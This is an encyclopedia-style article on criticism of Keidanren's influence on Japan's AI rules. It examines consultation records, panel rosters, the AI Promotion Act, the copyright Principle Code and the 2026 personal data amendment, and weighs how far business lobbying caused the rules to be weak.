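# Criticism of Keidanren's influence on Japanese AI policy

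## Keidanren and its place in the making of Japan's AI rules

Keidanren, the Japan Business Federation, is Japan's main association of large companies. Its representatives sit on government panels on artificial intelligence, and it publishes policy proposals and sends ministries written opinions on draft rules. Japan's current AI rules rely largely on voluntary action by companies and impose very few binding requirements. Creators' organizations, lawyers, consumer groups and people concerned with AI safety have criticized the rules for this, and some of these critics blame business lobbying.

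The companies behind Keidanren are mostly old and large. Keidanren's April 2021 list of committee chairs, *委員長等一覧*, includes chairmen and presidents of Hitachi, the excavator maker Komatsu, the phone company KDDI, Omron and the insurer Tokio Marine. These companies have different stakes in AI rules, so any position Keidanren publishes is presumably already a compromise among its members.

Several Keidanren committees handle AI, according to its plan of committee work for fiscal 2025, *2025年度 政策委員会等活動計画* (2025). The Digital Economy Promotion Committee follows and comments on the revision of Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information. The committee on intellectual property and international standards presses for an intellectual property system suited to AI. The Industrial Competitiveness Committee includes AI and robots among its priority fields. The Creative Economy Committee, which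 promotes Japan's entertainment industry, monitors generative AI. Keidanren therefore has to consider content businesses as well as technology companies.

### The Guidelines and the Act

Most of the argument is about two documents. The older is the AI Guidelines for Business, which the communications and economy ministries issued in April 2024 and have updated since. It sorts businesses into developers, providers and users of AI, and gives each group advice in addition to a common set of principles. *AI事業者ガイドライン(第1.0版)について*, a set of slides by an economy ministry official, Iino (2024), traces it back through government guidelines from 2017, 2019 and 2022.

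The other is the AI Promotion Act, which Parliament passed on 28 May 2025 and which took full effect on 1 September 2025. It sets out principles, creates a headquarters of all cabinet ministers under the prime minister, and requires the government to write a national AI plan and study cases in which AI harms people's rights. Its one direct duty for companies is to cooperate with government measures. The Cabinet Office's one-page outline, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, words this as something companies must do. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a think tank on data law, interprets it more loosely as a duty to make reasonable efforts. Either way, a company that does not cooperate faces no fine. Officials can offer guidance and advice, and FPF, relying on Japanese press reports, thinks they could probably also publicly name companies in serious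 cases.

The outline gives two reasons for the law, one that favors promoting AI and one that favors regulating it. Japan ranked twelfth in the world for private AI investment in 2023, with about $0.7 billion compared with $67.2 billion in the United States. The public is also uneasy about AI. In a KPMG survey, 77% of Japanese respondents thought AI needed regulation, more than in the United States, Germany or China, and only 13% thought existing rules made it safe to use.

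The Guidelines are soft law, which the state expects companies to follow but cannot punish them for ignoring. Hard law imposes legal duties that the state can enforce. The Act is a statute, but for companies it works much like soft law. The Penal Code and industry-specific statutes also apply to AI.

### How Keidanren reaches policy

Keidanren lobbies openly. Its 2025 plan uses the verb *hatarakikakeru*, roughly "to press" or "to work on" someone, throughout, usually with the government as the object.

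One route is a seat on an expert panel. *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 構成員*, the communications ministry's November 2025 roster for its AI council, lists Nobuhiro Endo, a Keidanren vice chair and special adviser to the electronics company NEC. The council was among the bodies that worked on the draft Guidelines, according to the official outline, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）の概要*, but the 2025 roster does not show who sat on it then. Keidanren has a lesser role on the economy ministry's panel on AI contracts, where it is only an observer, according to *AI利活用に伴う契約時の留意事項検討会 委員等名簿*. The panel's six full members are four lawyers, a law professor and the head of a public cyber-technology laboratory.

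Written opinions are the most open route, because anyone can send one. When the communications and economy ministries put the draft Guidelines out for comment in January and February 2024, they received 441 comments from 47 organizations and 3,506 from individuals. The ministries' *「AI事業者ガイドライン案」に対するご意見及びその考え方* lists Keidanren among the organizations, along with magazine publishers, the record industry and an anime workers' and producers' federation. Keidanren also publishes proposals without waiting for a consultation. Its October 2023 AI strategy, *AI活用戦略 Ⅱ*, treats whether to use AI as already settled and calls for both an "AI-Powered" society and risk management.

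Panels also question outsiders at hearings. At a hearing on 12 September 2024, a Google policy official was among the guests, while Keidanren's representative took part as a member of the panel (Cabinet Office, *第4回 AI制度研究会 議事要旨*, 2024).

Under the 2025 plan, Keidanren's political committee is also to hold policy dialogues with leaders of the government and the ruling party, urge member companies to build closer ties with politics, and grade the main parties' policies. The plan does not mention AI in connection with these activities. Consultations produce documents and panels produce minutes, but a talk with a party leader may leave no record that an outsider can check. This lack of evidence makes it harder to prove Keidanren's influence or rule it out.

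### The AI Institutional Study Group

The AI Institutional Study Group, the Cabinet Office panel whose interim report led to the AI Promotion Act, is the best example of several of these routes operating at once. The law firm White & Case finds in *Japan's first AI legislation becomes law* that the Act's goals and principles largely follow the group's recommendations.

The AI Strategy Council, the government's senior panel of AI experts, created the group in the summer of 2024. Under the council's founding document, *「ＡＩ制度研究会」の設置について（案）* (2024), meetings were closed to the public in principle, and the chair would publish minutes but could withhold parts. At a joint meeting on 2 August 2024, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the group four principles, which one member later quoted in *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* (Kudo, 2024). The first was to balance risk and innovation, with guidelines as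 the base and measures scaled to the size of the risk.

The roster, the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ制度研究会 構成員名簿*, has fourteen names.

| Interest | Members |
|---|---|
| Industry (5) | Miho Naganuma (Keidanren and NEC); Ryutaro Okada (Japan Deep Learning Association); Koichiro Okamoto (a software industry association and his own company); Yuri Nakao (Fujitsu); Mihoko Matsubara (NTT) |
| Universities (5) | Yutaka Matsuo, chair (Tokyo); Naoto Ikegai (Hitotsubashi); Fumiko Kudo (Osaka); Yuko Harayama (Tohoku, emeritus); Susumu Hirano (Chuo) |
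| Law firms (2) | Keiji Tonomura; Shinnosuke Fukuoka |
| Public AI safety body (1) | Akiko Murakami, head of the AI Safety Institute |
| Consumers (1) | Yuka Kakinuma (National Association of Consumer Affairs Advisors) |

Naganuma led a working group on international strategy in Keidanren's Digital Economy Promotion Committee and had a senior post at NEC, and so carried the interests of both the federation and a company. Industry had five of the fourteen seats, as many as the universities. The two lawyers both work at large commercial firms, but counting them with industry, which would bring its total to seven, is a stretch without knowing whom they advise. The lack of representation for other groups is clearer. Consumers had one seat, and no member represented writers, artists, performers or publishers. The closest to a representative for them was Yohei Sadoshima, president of Cork, an agency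 for manga artists and novelists, who sat on the parent council and attended some of the joint meetings.

The group's draft report was open for comment from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. Its central idea was to respect companies' initiative and use legal regulation only for problems that voluntary effort could not be expected to solve. The AI Strategy Council and Study Group's *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), the secretariat's digest of the results, counts 4,557 comments: 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organizations.

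Individuals mostly wanted more legislation. They thought existing statutes and guidelines were inadequate and asked for rules with penalties. They also wanted compulsory disclosure of training data and watermarks or similar measures against deepfakes. Nearly a quarter of their comments (975) dealt with the section on existing law and soft law. Some asked the government to appoint owners of works used for training to the panel, or at least to hear from them. These comments criticized weak regulation and the panel's membership, not Keidanren by name. The 1,868 individuals chose to take part, so they were not a representative sample of the public, but the KPMG figure suggests that their wish for regulation was not unusual.

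According to the secretariat's summary, organizations worried about investigations and certification. They wanted the government to respect trade secrets, limit paperwork, define terms and duties clearly, and keep Japan's rules in line with those abroad. The summary understates some sharp disagreement. The Japan Association of New Economy, a rival business federation, argued that penalties could discourage innovation, and Fujitsu wanted the government to try existing laws and guidelines first. But the newspaper publishers' association asked the government to require AI companies to disclose training data, and the anime federation asked for compulsory watermarking. Not all technology companies opposed binding law. NTT Data thought it would be useful to legally require developers to pass information to the companies offering their systems.

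Keidanren is not among the 38 organizations. NEC, Fujitsu and the consumer advisers' association are, although all three had people on the panel. The file is therefore good evidence of what several large companies wanted, but it does not directly show Keidanren's position.

The secretariat revised the draft by updating the passage on American policy, adding labour law and the suicide prevention act to a table of relevant statutes, and inserting a line on retraining and AI literacy. It also mentioned that there are examples of duties to tell people when a service uses AI and to label AI-generated content. To individuals who had asked for penalties, it offered new wording under which the government would consider further non-binding guidelines on improper outputs, disclosure of risks and suitable transparency about training data. It gave its standard reply to the request for rights holders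 on the panel, saying that the opinion had been noted and might inform later policy.

At a half-hour joint meeting on 4 February 2025, the secretariat told members that the revisions did not change the report's substance, and the members approved it without objection. The minutes, the Cabinet Office's *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), omit the speakers' names from the discussion. One member supported the report on behalf of the business world and spoke of "AI Powered" companies and society, the slogan of Keidanren's 2023 strategy. Naganuma, who attended, is the most likely speaker, but this is a guess. Another member said that the state's duty to protect life, property and rights could at times outweigh short-term innovation. Kakinuma, the consumer representative, also attended and did not object to the report.

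### Weak rules, lobbying and cause

Critics often treat three separate claims as one: that the rules are weak, that business asked for weak rules, and that the rules are weak because business asked. Someone can accept the first two and still doubt the third.

To show that the rules are weak, one has to read them and compare them with others. The Act has no fines, whereas South Korea's AI law allows fines of up to 30 million won (about $21,000) and the European Union's up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to FPF. Whether this difference is a fault is a separate question. The Cabinet Office's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025) records that in June 2025 a member of the AI Strategy Council called the lack of penalties a possible strength, arguing that regulators with heavy powers often hesitate to use them in grey areas.

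Evidence of what Keidanren asked for has to come from its own written opinions or from representatives speaking on its behalf. A comment against penalties from the Japan Association of New Economy is not evidence of Keidanren's position, and a comment from NEC is only weak evidence.

It is much harder to show that Keidanren caused the outcome. A match between its wishes and the final text is weak evidence of influence if the ministries were already moving toward that approach, as the voluntary guidelines dating from 2017 and Kishida's instructions of August 2024 suggest. Keidanren may, however, have helped to shape that earlier approach. Better evidence would be a draft that changed after Keidanren objected to it, an official's account of why it changed, or a case in which Keidanren asked for one thing and the government did another.

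## Accountability in the AI guidelines and the AI Promotion Act

The clearest record of Keidanren asking the government to change an AI rule dates from 2019, when a governance panel under the communications ministry's AI council was drafting guidelines for people and organizations that use AI. The ministries later merged these guidelines with two other texts to make the AI Guidelines for Business, according to their outline.

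On 30 May 2019 Keidanren's AI task force sent the panel a three-page opinion, *AIガバナンス検討会の検討についての意見*. The task force accepted that the guidelines were soft law and would not regulate anyone, but worried that a government text with this much social influence could still discourage companies from using AI. It also complained that the draft listed principles without explaining how to put them into practice, which made it feel like regulation.

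### The 2019 requests and their result

The table sets each request beside the final *ＡＩ利活用ガイドライン*, which the council issued on 9 August 2019.

| What Keidanren asked for | What the final text did |
|---|---|
| A milder title than "AI Utilization Guidelines", such as "a consideration of issues for AI utilization" | Kept the title and added a subtitle, "Practical Reference for AI Utilization" |
| A clear statement of which technologies and activities count as AI and which are ordinary IT | Kept the definition and scope of the May draft |
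| New categories of developer, provider and user, because many companies build AI services for their own business | Kept the categories, with a footnote from the May draft telling such companies to read the 2017 development guidelines as well |
| A structure that companies can easily apply to concrete cases | Left this for later work on case studies |
| Separate lists of minimum requirements and of items recommended only in some fields | Made no such lists, but added that users should consider the features of their field when choosing among the ten principles |
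| A statement of which items can conflict | Added a footnote pointing to an annex on trade-offs |
| A recommendation that the parties sign clear contracts | Included no principle on contracts |

Keidanren asked the panel to clarify which systems the guidelines cover, but did not ask it to cover fewer. The guidelines define AI as software that changes its own outputs or program while in use, for instance by learning from data, together with systems that contain such software. They apply to systems that can connect to a network. The May draft has the same wording. An undated draft that appears to be older lists no definition section in its table of contents, so the panel seems to have added one later. The drafts do not show whether Keidanren prompted the addition.

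Keidanren pressed harder in the public consultation from 15 June to 2 July. The ministry received only fifteen submissions, seven of them from organizations, and published them in *「ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書２０１９（案）に関する意見募集」に対して提出された意見*. The task force warned that business could not support the council's report unless the council dealt properly with the task force's points. It argued that some Japanese "guidelines" work in practice as standards, so companies would spend money on complying with this one too. It added that if the council insisted on the title, the task force would have to conclude that the guidelines were not really meant to be non-binding.

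The council (AIネットワーク社会推進会議) published its answers in *報告書2019（案）に関する意見募集に寄せられた主な意見に対する考え方*. The council reproduced Keidanren's argument about the title but left out the threat and the accusation. Fujitsu had also objected to the title and suggested a subtitle as an alternative to renaming the document. The council chose that milder option, so even the most visible change cannot be credited to Keidanren alone.

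The final guidelines were less favorable to industry than the draft on a related point. The preface to the May draft stated that the guidelines did not aim to regulate. The final preface omits that sentence and explains the guidelines' legal status in a footnote. JEITA, the electronics industry association, asked the council to move the footnote into the main text, but the council refused, saying the guidelines were self-evidently soft law.

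One of Keidanren's requests in June would have made the guidelines stricter than the government was willing to make them. Keidanren wanted them to say that fairness, accountability and transparency were close to mandatory for certain uses of AI. It warned that companies that left racial or gender bias in their systems risked their reputations and enormous damages. It also asked the council to specify when a company should follow an item and when the item was optional. The council replied that its report already noted the international importance of these values, and put off the question of conditions until it had concrete cases. The request was partly self-interested, since a short list of firm requirements would have left companies freer everywhere else.

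Business comments also strengthened the definition of accountability. In the May draft, accountability meant explaining a decision to the people it affected and compensating them where necessary. JEITA asked for a requirement to identify who was responsible, and the council added it. The messaging company LINE wanted the reference to compensation moved from a footnote to the main text, while one individual wanted it deleted, arguing that liability is a matter for the law. The council left it in the footnote.

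Keidanren's role in the later texts is less well documented. The list of commenters on the 2024 AI Guidelines for Business does not show what Keidanren asked for, and Keidanren is absent from the list for the Study Group's draft report. The best evidence of its views on hard law comes from its 2021 opinion on the European Union's AI bill and its 2023 AI strategy.

### What the Act requires, with an example

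Two articles of the AI Promotion Act matter most for companies. Keita Nakayama of Waseda University explains them in a conference paper, *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025). Article 7, the main article on companies' responsibilities, gives two duties to businesses that develop, provide or use AI. They must cooperate with national and local government measures, and they must try to use AI actively to run more efficiently and create new industries.

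Under Article 16, the government carries out surveys and research and, based on the results, can guide or advise companies, give them information and take "other necessary measures". Neither article carries a penalty.

Suppose a staffing agency buys a tool that screens job applications, and the tool systematically ranks women below equally qualified men. The government learns of this from a newspaper. It can open an inquiry and ask the agency and the tool's developer for information, and Article 7 obliges both to cooperate. If the government finds bias, it can advise the developer to correct the tool and the agency to stop using it in the meantime. It can also warn other companies that use the tool.

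The government cannot use the Act to order the tool off the market or to fine anyone. It may also have trouble getting the evidence. When the Upper House Cabinet Committee approved the bill on 27 May 2025, it attached a supplementary resolution, a legally non-binding statement of what Parliament expects from the government. The committee wanted officials to collect information quickly when AI violates people's rights. It also wanted them to respect trade secrets and avoid demanding excessive disclosure. A developer could cite the second request if it declined to hand over its training data.

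The Act gives the rejected applicant no claim to compensation. She can turn to the general law of damages or to Japan's equal employment law, which bans sex discrimination in hiring. But first she has to find out that an AI system ranked her and that it ranked women lower, and the Act does not require anyone to tell her.

### The lack of penalties

Many individuals who commented on the Study Group's report had asked for penalties, and committees in both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament, saw weaknesses in the law. The Lower House Cabinet Committee passed a resolution asking the government to consider effective measures against companies that ignore guidance on matters that could pose serious risks. The Upper House committee's resolution dropped the condition of serious risk and added foreign companies. Both committees also asked the government to consider regulation in proportion to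 the risk if new dangers appeared that existing laws and guidelines could not handle. Neither resolution mentions Keidanren or lobbying.

Keidanren's fullest statement on penalties is in its opinion on the EU bill, *欧州AI規制法案に対する意見* (2021). It objected that the fines were very high and covered too many kinds of conduct, which could make companies overcautious in Europe. It wanted penalties to depend on the type of violation, the profit made and whether the company had acted in bad faith, but it did not ask the EU to drop fines altogether. Japan's Act, which has no fines, is therefore lighter than what Keidanren requested from the EU. This does not prove that Keidanren would have accepted fines in Japan, because an organization responding to a bill with many fines will naturally start by asking for smaller ones.

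In the same opinion, Keidanren opposed letting regulators see source code. It wanted them to ask the company for an explanation first, and it cited the trade agreement between Japan and the EU, which bans demands for source code. The Diet committees were similarly cautious about disclosure. However, other business organizations had asked for protection of trade secrets in the Study Group's consultation, so the similarity does not show that Keidanren influenced the committees.

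Defenders of the Act often argue that existing laws already cover the harms AI can cause. Keidanren made a narrower version of this argument in 2021, when it asked the EU not to add excessive rules in fields such as medical devices, where independent bodies already certify products. The argument is reasonable for medical scanners but much less persuasive for hiring tools, which nobody has to certify before an employer uses them.

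Keidanren's 2023 strategy called for appropriate rules where AI affects human life, human rights or the shape of society, and for no excessive restrictions elsewhere. Screening job applicants surely affects their rights, so the strategy, read literally, would support closer control of the hiring tool than Articles 7 and 16 provide. But the Japanese word for "rules" here, *kiritsu*, is broad enough to include voluntary guidelines, and the summary of the strategy does not specify which kind Keidanren meant.

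### Unclear duties and unclear liability

Nakayama instead criticizes the Act for leaving companies unsure where the legal limits lie and what precautions they need to take. He says this uncertainty may itself hold back innovation, though he accepts that omitting penalties helps to protect Japanese research and competitiveness. He does not mention Keidanren or lobbying.

This is close to what Keidanren told the EU in 2021, when it complained that vague definitions of banned and high-risk AI could discourage investment in Europe and hold back new AI companies. It asked for examples and guidance before the law took effect. It also asked which functions of a home camera system, such as fire detection or baby monitoring, would count as safety components.

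The two arguments lead to different policies. Removing a vague rule, or at least the fine, helps companies that fear breaking it, while those that don't know what is expected of them need the state to write a clear rule. Keidanren has used both arguments, and in 2019 it asked the council to separate what companies must do from what they may do. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to draft binding duties clearly, but a poor reason to have none.

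Nakayama's other main concern is liability. The Act has no general rule on whether the researcher, the business or the owner is responsible if an AI product injures someone. He notes that work on this question is under way for self-driving cars and medical AI, but finds no overall framework.

Keidanren also wants responsibilities clarified. In its 2021 opinion, it warned that strictly regulating only providers could hinder the development of trustworthy AI. It argued that users should also bear responsibility, including for malicious use and for misuse that the provider had warned them about. Providers that had examined the risks to a certain standard should be able to avoid liability. The 2023 strategy was more even-handed, calling for clear responsibilities for developers, service providers and users.

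The developer of the hiring tool cannot control an agency that feeds it the wrong data or ignores the instructions. But most of Keidanren's specific proposals in 2021 would have moved liability away from providers. An injured person might then have a claim only against a small user that cannot pay, while the company that understood the system best owed nothing. Many of Keidanren's members mainly buy AI and would bear more of the burden under this arrangement, so Keidanren is not simply speaking for AI vendors.

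Nakayama credits the Act with giving officials a statutory basis for acting, and he expects laws for particular industries to build on it. He also raises the possibility of standardizing Japan's legislation to keep it consistent with international rules.

Keidanren also wants Japan's AI rules to be consistent with those abroad. In its 2023 strategy, it warned against "Galapagos" rules, a Japanese expression for things that develop in isolation and fit nowhere else. Consistency is a sensible aim for companies that sell in many countries, but it does not determine how strict Japan's rules should be. Matching the EU would mean adding binding duties and fines. Keidanren also warned in the strategy that new rules in various countries could restrict AI too much, so it was not proposing that Japan adopt every foreign rule.

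### Takagi's post and the Diet vote

On 1 March 2025, the day after the government submitted the AI promotion bill, the security and privacy researcher Hiromitsu Takagi published a blog post, *日本版 AI Act 法案を生成AIが盛大にディスる*, containing a long critique written by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Takagi had given the model the bill and asked it to criticize the bill harshly. The critique faults the bill for lacking sanctions, independent oversight and rights for people affected by automated decisions.

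One line in the post comes close to blaming business lobbying. After Takagi remarked that the experts had apparently not understood the problem either, the model listed possible reasons why good advice might have been lost. One was "regulatory capture by industry interests seeking minimal compliance burdens", meaning that the regulated companies had gained control of the process. The output contains no evidence for this and names no organization. Citing it as Takagi's accusation, or as an accusation against Keidanren, would misrepresent it.

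Takagi's own opinions are in his short prompts. He complained that the bill treated leaks as the only concern about personal data and contained no trace of fairness. He thinks people in Japan mistake the personal information law for a law against leaks. He also asked whether the experts had been asleep. He was criticizing the bill and the people who advised on it, and he admitted that he had been too busy to comment during the consultation.

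In the Lower House committee, the Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi voted against the bill. Two larger opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Nippon Ishin, voted for it with the governing coalition. The Communist Party's reported objection was to military use of AI. According to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), the party's Tetsuya Shiokawa noted that the bill called AI important for security. He cited joint research with the United States on unmanned aircraft and a Mitsubishi Heavy Industries concept for drones that could carry offensive weapons. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible, answered that Japan did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons, but Shiokawa wanted a promise to keep AI out of military use altogether.

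That account contains no argument about Keidanren or business influence on the bill, and Mitsubishi appears in it only as an arms maker. Sources also conflict on the date of the committee vote. Japan Press Weekly gives 18 April 2025, but the committee's resolution, which would normally follow the vote immediately, is dated 24 April.

### Risks that nobody intends

In the 2019 consultation, one individual pointed out that many copies of the same AI, receiving the same data over a network, would all react the same way at the same time. This could overload systems or destabilize parts of society without anyone misusing AI. The commenter wanted legal limits on how many AI systems in each field could share the same algorithm or knowledge. The council replied that an annex already covered identical decisions by many systems, and that any numerical limit would depend on the kind of load and the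 design of the network.

The final guidelines, which were voluntary, asked providers and business users to consider that linked AI might become uncontrollable, to analyse the risks and to share the results with the companies they connect to. The guidelines' definition also left room for artificial general intelligence, a system able to handle a broad range of tasks. In 2025 both Diet committees went a little further and asked the government to promote research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes.

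Keidanren approached risk differently in its 2020 opinion on an EU policy paper, which it summarized for a government meeting in *AIの活用に関する経団連の考え方* (2021). It argued that AI is a tool whose risk comes from how people use it and who operates it, and that the EU should therefore define high-risk applications or operators rather than label the technology itself high-risk. It also thought it unwise to regulate future AI by present standards. Judging risk by use and operator works well for the hiring tool, which is harmless until an employer relies on it, but less well for the 2019 commenter's example, in which every operator might be using the system as intended.

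## Creators' rights and personal data

Most of Japan's AI rules are voluntary, but binding statutes govern copyright and personal data. The Copyright Act already lets companies train AI on other people's works without permission, and a 2026 amendment will allow something similar for personal data. Keidanren wanted a clearer exception for copyright and a wider one for personal data.

### Training on copyrighted works

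Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act, in force since 2019, lets anyone copy a work without permission if the purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or feelings it expresses. The statute lists data analysis as an example, and AI training usually qualifies. The exception does not apply if the copier also wants people to enjoy the work, or if the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright holder's interests.

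Article 30-4 normally allows a company to copy millions of illustrations from the web to teach its image model what drawings generally look like, even if the artists object. If the company then trains the model further on one manga artist's pages so that users can generate recognizable copies of her drawings, it probably needs her permission, because it now wants people to enjoy her work. Imitating only her style is a harder case, since copyright does not protect style.

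In the outline of its 2023 strategy, Keidanren asks the government to clarify Article 30-4 and add examples, so that companies can predict what the article allows. It also calls for a way to give rights holders a fair return, within technical limits. Keidanren hopes that Japan's strength in entertainment will help companies build profitable image and video models.

The proposal on fair returns is closer to what creators want than a critic of Keidanren might expect, perhaps because Keidanren also represents content businesses. But in the outline, Keidanren does not say who would pay, and it does not ask companies to get permission or disclose their training data. It also calls for conditions in which AI companies and users bear no risk of infringing rights. Licensing could achieve this, but so could taking away creators' right to sue, and Keidanren does not say which it means.

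Creators' and publishers' bodies have asked for more copyright protection. In August 2023, two months before Keidanren's strategy, the newspaper, magazine and book publishers' associations and a photographers' copyright body issued a joint statement, *生成AIに関する共同声明*. They complained that rights holders received nothing when their works were used in training, and wanted the authorities to reconsider how copyright protects rights holders. In October 2025, after OpenAI launched its video model Sora 2, the anti-piracy body CODA, which represents Japanese content companies, asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission.

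CODA was addressing OpenAI, and the publishers were addressing AI developers and the authorities. No creators' body appears to have answered Keidanren's strategy directly.

In March 2024 the Agency for Cultural Affairs published non-binding guidance, *AIと著作権に関する考え方について*, on the limits of Article 30-4. The guidance gave Keidanren some of the clarity it wanted, but the agency's advisory panel had taken up the subject in July 2023, before the strategy appeared. The guidance did not change the text of Article 30-4, so companies kept the exception and creators did not get a general right to refuse.

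### The Principle Code

Creators may also have trouble finding out whether a company used their work. Article 30-4 covers only training, so an artist can still sue for infringement if a finished model produces a picture close to hers. She has to show that the two pictures are similar and that the new one derives from hers. In an April 2026 opinion for a government panel on AI and intellectual property, CODA said that rights holders find it extremely difficult to prove this or to prove that a company trained on their work.

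The government responded with the Principle Code, which it adopted on 25 August 2026, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Urges AI Firms to Disclose Learning Data* (2026). The code applies to companies that develop generative AI or offer it to the public, including foreign companies that serve Japan.

The code uses a "comply or explain" method, which the government took from its code for institutional investors. Companies choose whether to accept the code. A company that accepts it must either follow each principle or say publicly why it does not. It posts its answers on its website and notifies the Cabinet Office, which publishes a list of participants but does not check what they write.

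Under the first principle, companies publish an overview of their models, the kinds of training data they use and the programs that collect it. They also report how they protect intellectual property, for instance by respecting paywalls and avoiding pirate sites.

The other two principles deal with individual questions. The manga artist can send a company the address of her web page and ask whether it was a source of training data. She has to show that she is taking or preparing legal action and promise to use the answer only for her stated purpose. A user who generates an image and then notices a similar one online can also ask, but has to supply the image and the prompt.

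CODA wanted companies to check for the work itself, including in videos that contain it, and not only for a web address. A footnote in the draft that the panel approved on 18 August 2026 rules out questions about individual works. This is a serious gap for an artist whose pages circulate on pirate sites, because a company could truthfully say it never collected data from her website even if it copied her pages from elsewhere.

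Even so, CODA did not ask for penalties, because it wanted to see first whether the code worked. The government received 2,161 comments on the draft between December 2025 and January 2026, 99 of them from organizations. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, *パブリックコメントで寄せられた主な意見* (2026), some commenters wanted a binding code, or legislation if some companies ignored a voluntary one. Another thought the code was groundbreaking because creators and users had so often been neglected.

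The government then softened the code. The earlier draft cited the EU's AI Act as a model, but the August draft does not. The secretariat said it wanted to avoid misunderstandings about a soft-law document, according to the minutes (Cabinet Secretariat, *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第13回）*, 2026). The August draft also exempts companies that only do research and specialized systems that are very unlikely to produce infringing output. Under the new text, the code does not force anyone to disclose trade secrets or security information. The draft also includes a request that people not condemn a company merely for withholding an item.

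One change went the other way. The secretariat deleted an exception for open-source software after both businesses and rights holders questioned it.

Keidanren's role is unclear. It may have been one of the 99 organizations, but no opinion from it on the code has been found. It also does not appear in the lists of documents for the two April hearings, in the Cabinet Secretariat's *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第11回）* (2026) and *AI時代の知的財産権検討会（第12回）* (2026). Newspaper, book and magazine publishers, broadcasters and the record industry all submitted material, as did several industry bodies, including JEITA, which gave its document only to panel members. The Japan Association of New Economy's objections of 26 January 2026 are public and detailed, but they do not represent Keidanren's position.

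The Communist Party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata, called the code gutted regulation that strongly reflected the wishes of businesses (*生成AI規制骨抜き*, 2026). The article was referring to companies that develop and provide AI, and did not name Keidanren. The changes made after the consultation partly support this criticism. But the December draft was already voluntary, so the consultation comments cannot explain why the code has no penalties.

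One panel member doubted that a company would voluntarily answer questions from someone about to sue it. The secretariat replied that it hoped for constructive behavior and would consider legislation if necessary. Yosuke Okada, head of the AI company ABEJA, welcomed the new draft as easier for AI businesses to follow.

Five companies filed on 26 October, the first day of filing, as Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in *生成AIの知財コード、届け出初日は5社 Googleは学習データの個別照会を実施せず*. Google declined to answer questions about individual web addresses. It argued that its models do not store the original data or addresses, that it has no reliable way to tell outsiders whether it used a particular page, and that answering could expose secrets. ABEJA also declined, because it does not hold the addresses its training data came from. SB Intuitions agreed to answer within reasonable limits, depending on what records it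 had kept.

SB Intuitions' answer suggests that a company with suitable records can run such checks, although they may be harder for Google. Nobody has the job of deciding whether Google's explanation is good enough. To get an answer from Google, the artist will probably have to go to court, where she can ask a judge to order the company to produce documents.

### Using personal data without consent

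Japan's personal information law normally requires a company to get people's consent before it gives their data to another company. Companies also need consent to collect sensitive data such as medical histories. In March 2025 the regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, proposed dropping these requirements for data that companies use only to produce statistics or similar general results. This would cover some AI development.

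In its opinion of 15 April 2025, Keidanren welcomed the commission's paper and said that the paper was partly a response to its own requests. Keidanren had reason to claim credit because its members expect results, but few documents link it so directly to a government proposal. It wanted an exception with fewer conditions than the commission had in mind. The table compares Keidanren's requests with the amendment that the Diet passed on 10 July 2026, as the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (2026) explains it in *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*.

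| What Keidanren asked for | What the amendment does |
|---|---|
| No requirement that results be "general" | Covers results about trends or characteristics, as long as they contain no information about individuals |
| A clear statement of which AI development qualifies | Leaves the details to the commission's rules and guidelines |
| Permission for recipients to pass data on for the same purpose | Bans this |
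| Lighter publication duties, such as not naming each recipient every time | Requires companies to publish the names of both giver and recipient |
| No publication duty when collecting sensitive data that is already public | Allows collection without consent, but the company must first publish what it plans to do |
| No substitute measures when a company need not notify people of a low-risk leak | Lets companies skip the notice if they take a substitute measure |

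Keidanren got the exception but lost on most of the conditions it had objected to.

Under the amendment, a hospital could, for example, give an AI developer the records of 10,000 patients without asking them, to train a model on patterns in a disease. Officials confirmed in the Diet that the exception can cover unpublished medical histories with names attached. The hospital would break the law if it carelessly left in names that the developer plainly did not need and that were easy to remove. It would also have to sign a written agreement with the developer, and doctors' duty of confidentiality would still apply.

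The exception would generally not cover a tool that scores individual job applicants, because its results are about particular people. Companies also cannot use the data for personalized advertising.

Two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democrats and Komeito, and a smaller group proposed excluding sensitive data from the exception, but the Upper House committee voted this down. Critics also noted that an existing law allows only certified businesses to handle medical records, and thought it odd that the general law would now be looser than the special one. The government replied that certification would create a barrier to entry and defeat the purpose of the exception.

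An expert witness objected that training a foundation model does not make the data anonymous. An attacker may be able to recover personal information from the model, or work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The government answered that companies would have to process the data until it no longer related to individuals, and that this would make the risk very low. It also admitted that no general technique can prove that a model has completely erased someone's data. It still rejected advance review and compulsory outside audits, so the public will depend heavily on companies' own precautions and on investigations after something goes wrong.

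The supplementary resolutions from the two chambers of the Diet also differed slightly. The Lower House committee warned against interpreting the exception too narrowly, which was close to Keidanren's view. The Upper House committee wanted a "proper" interpretation and told the government to consider the risk that AI models might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them. None of the critics in Watanabe's account of the debates mentions Keidanren.

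### The surcharge

Under the old law, a company that misused personal data could sometimes stop when the commission ordered it to and keep the money it had made. An administrative surcharge, a financial penalty that the regulator itself imposes, is meant to prevent this. The commission's interim report of June 2024 recorded strong opposition to the surcharge from business groups.

Keidanren's April 2025 opinion does not mention surcharges and leaves the whole enforcement part of the commission's paper for separate, careful discussion. This is consistent with opposition to surcharges but does not establish it. Keidanren also described the paper as only a starting point for debate.

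The government submitted no amendment to the Diet in 2025. Business opposition to the surcharge may have caused the delay, but the exception also needed work, and Keidanren itself had complained that much of the plan was unclear. The cabinet approved a bill that included both the surcharge and the exception on 7 April 2026.

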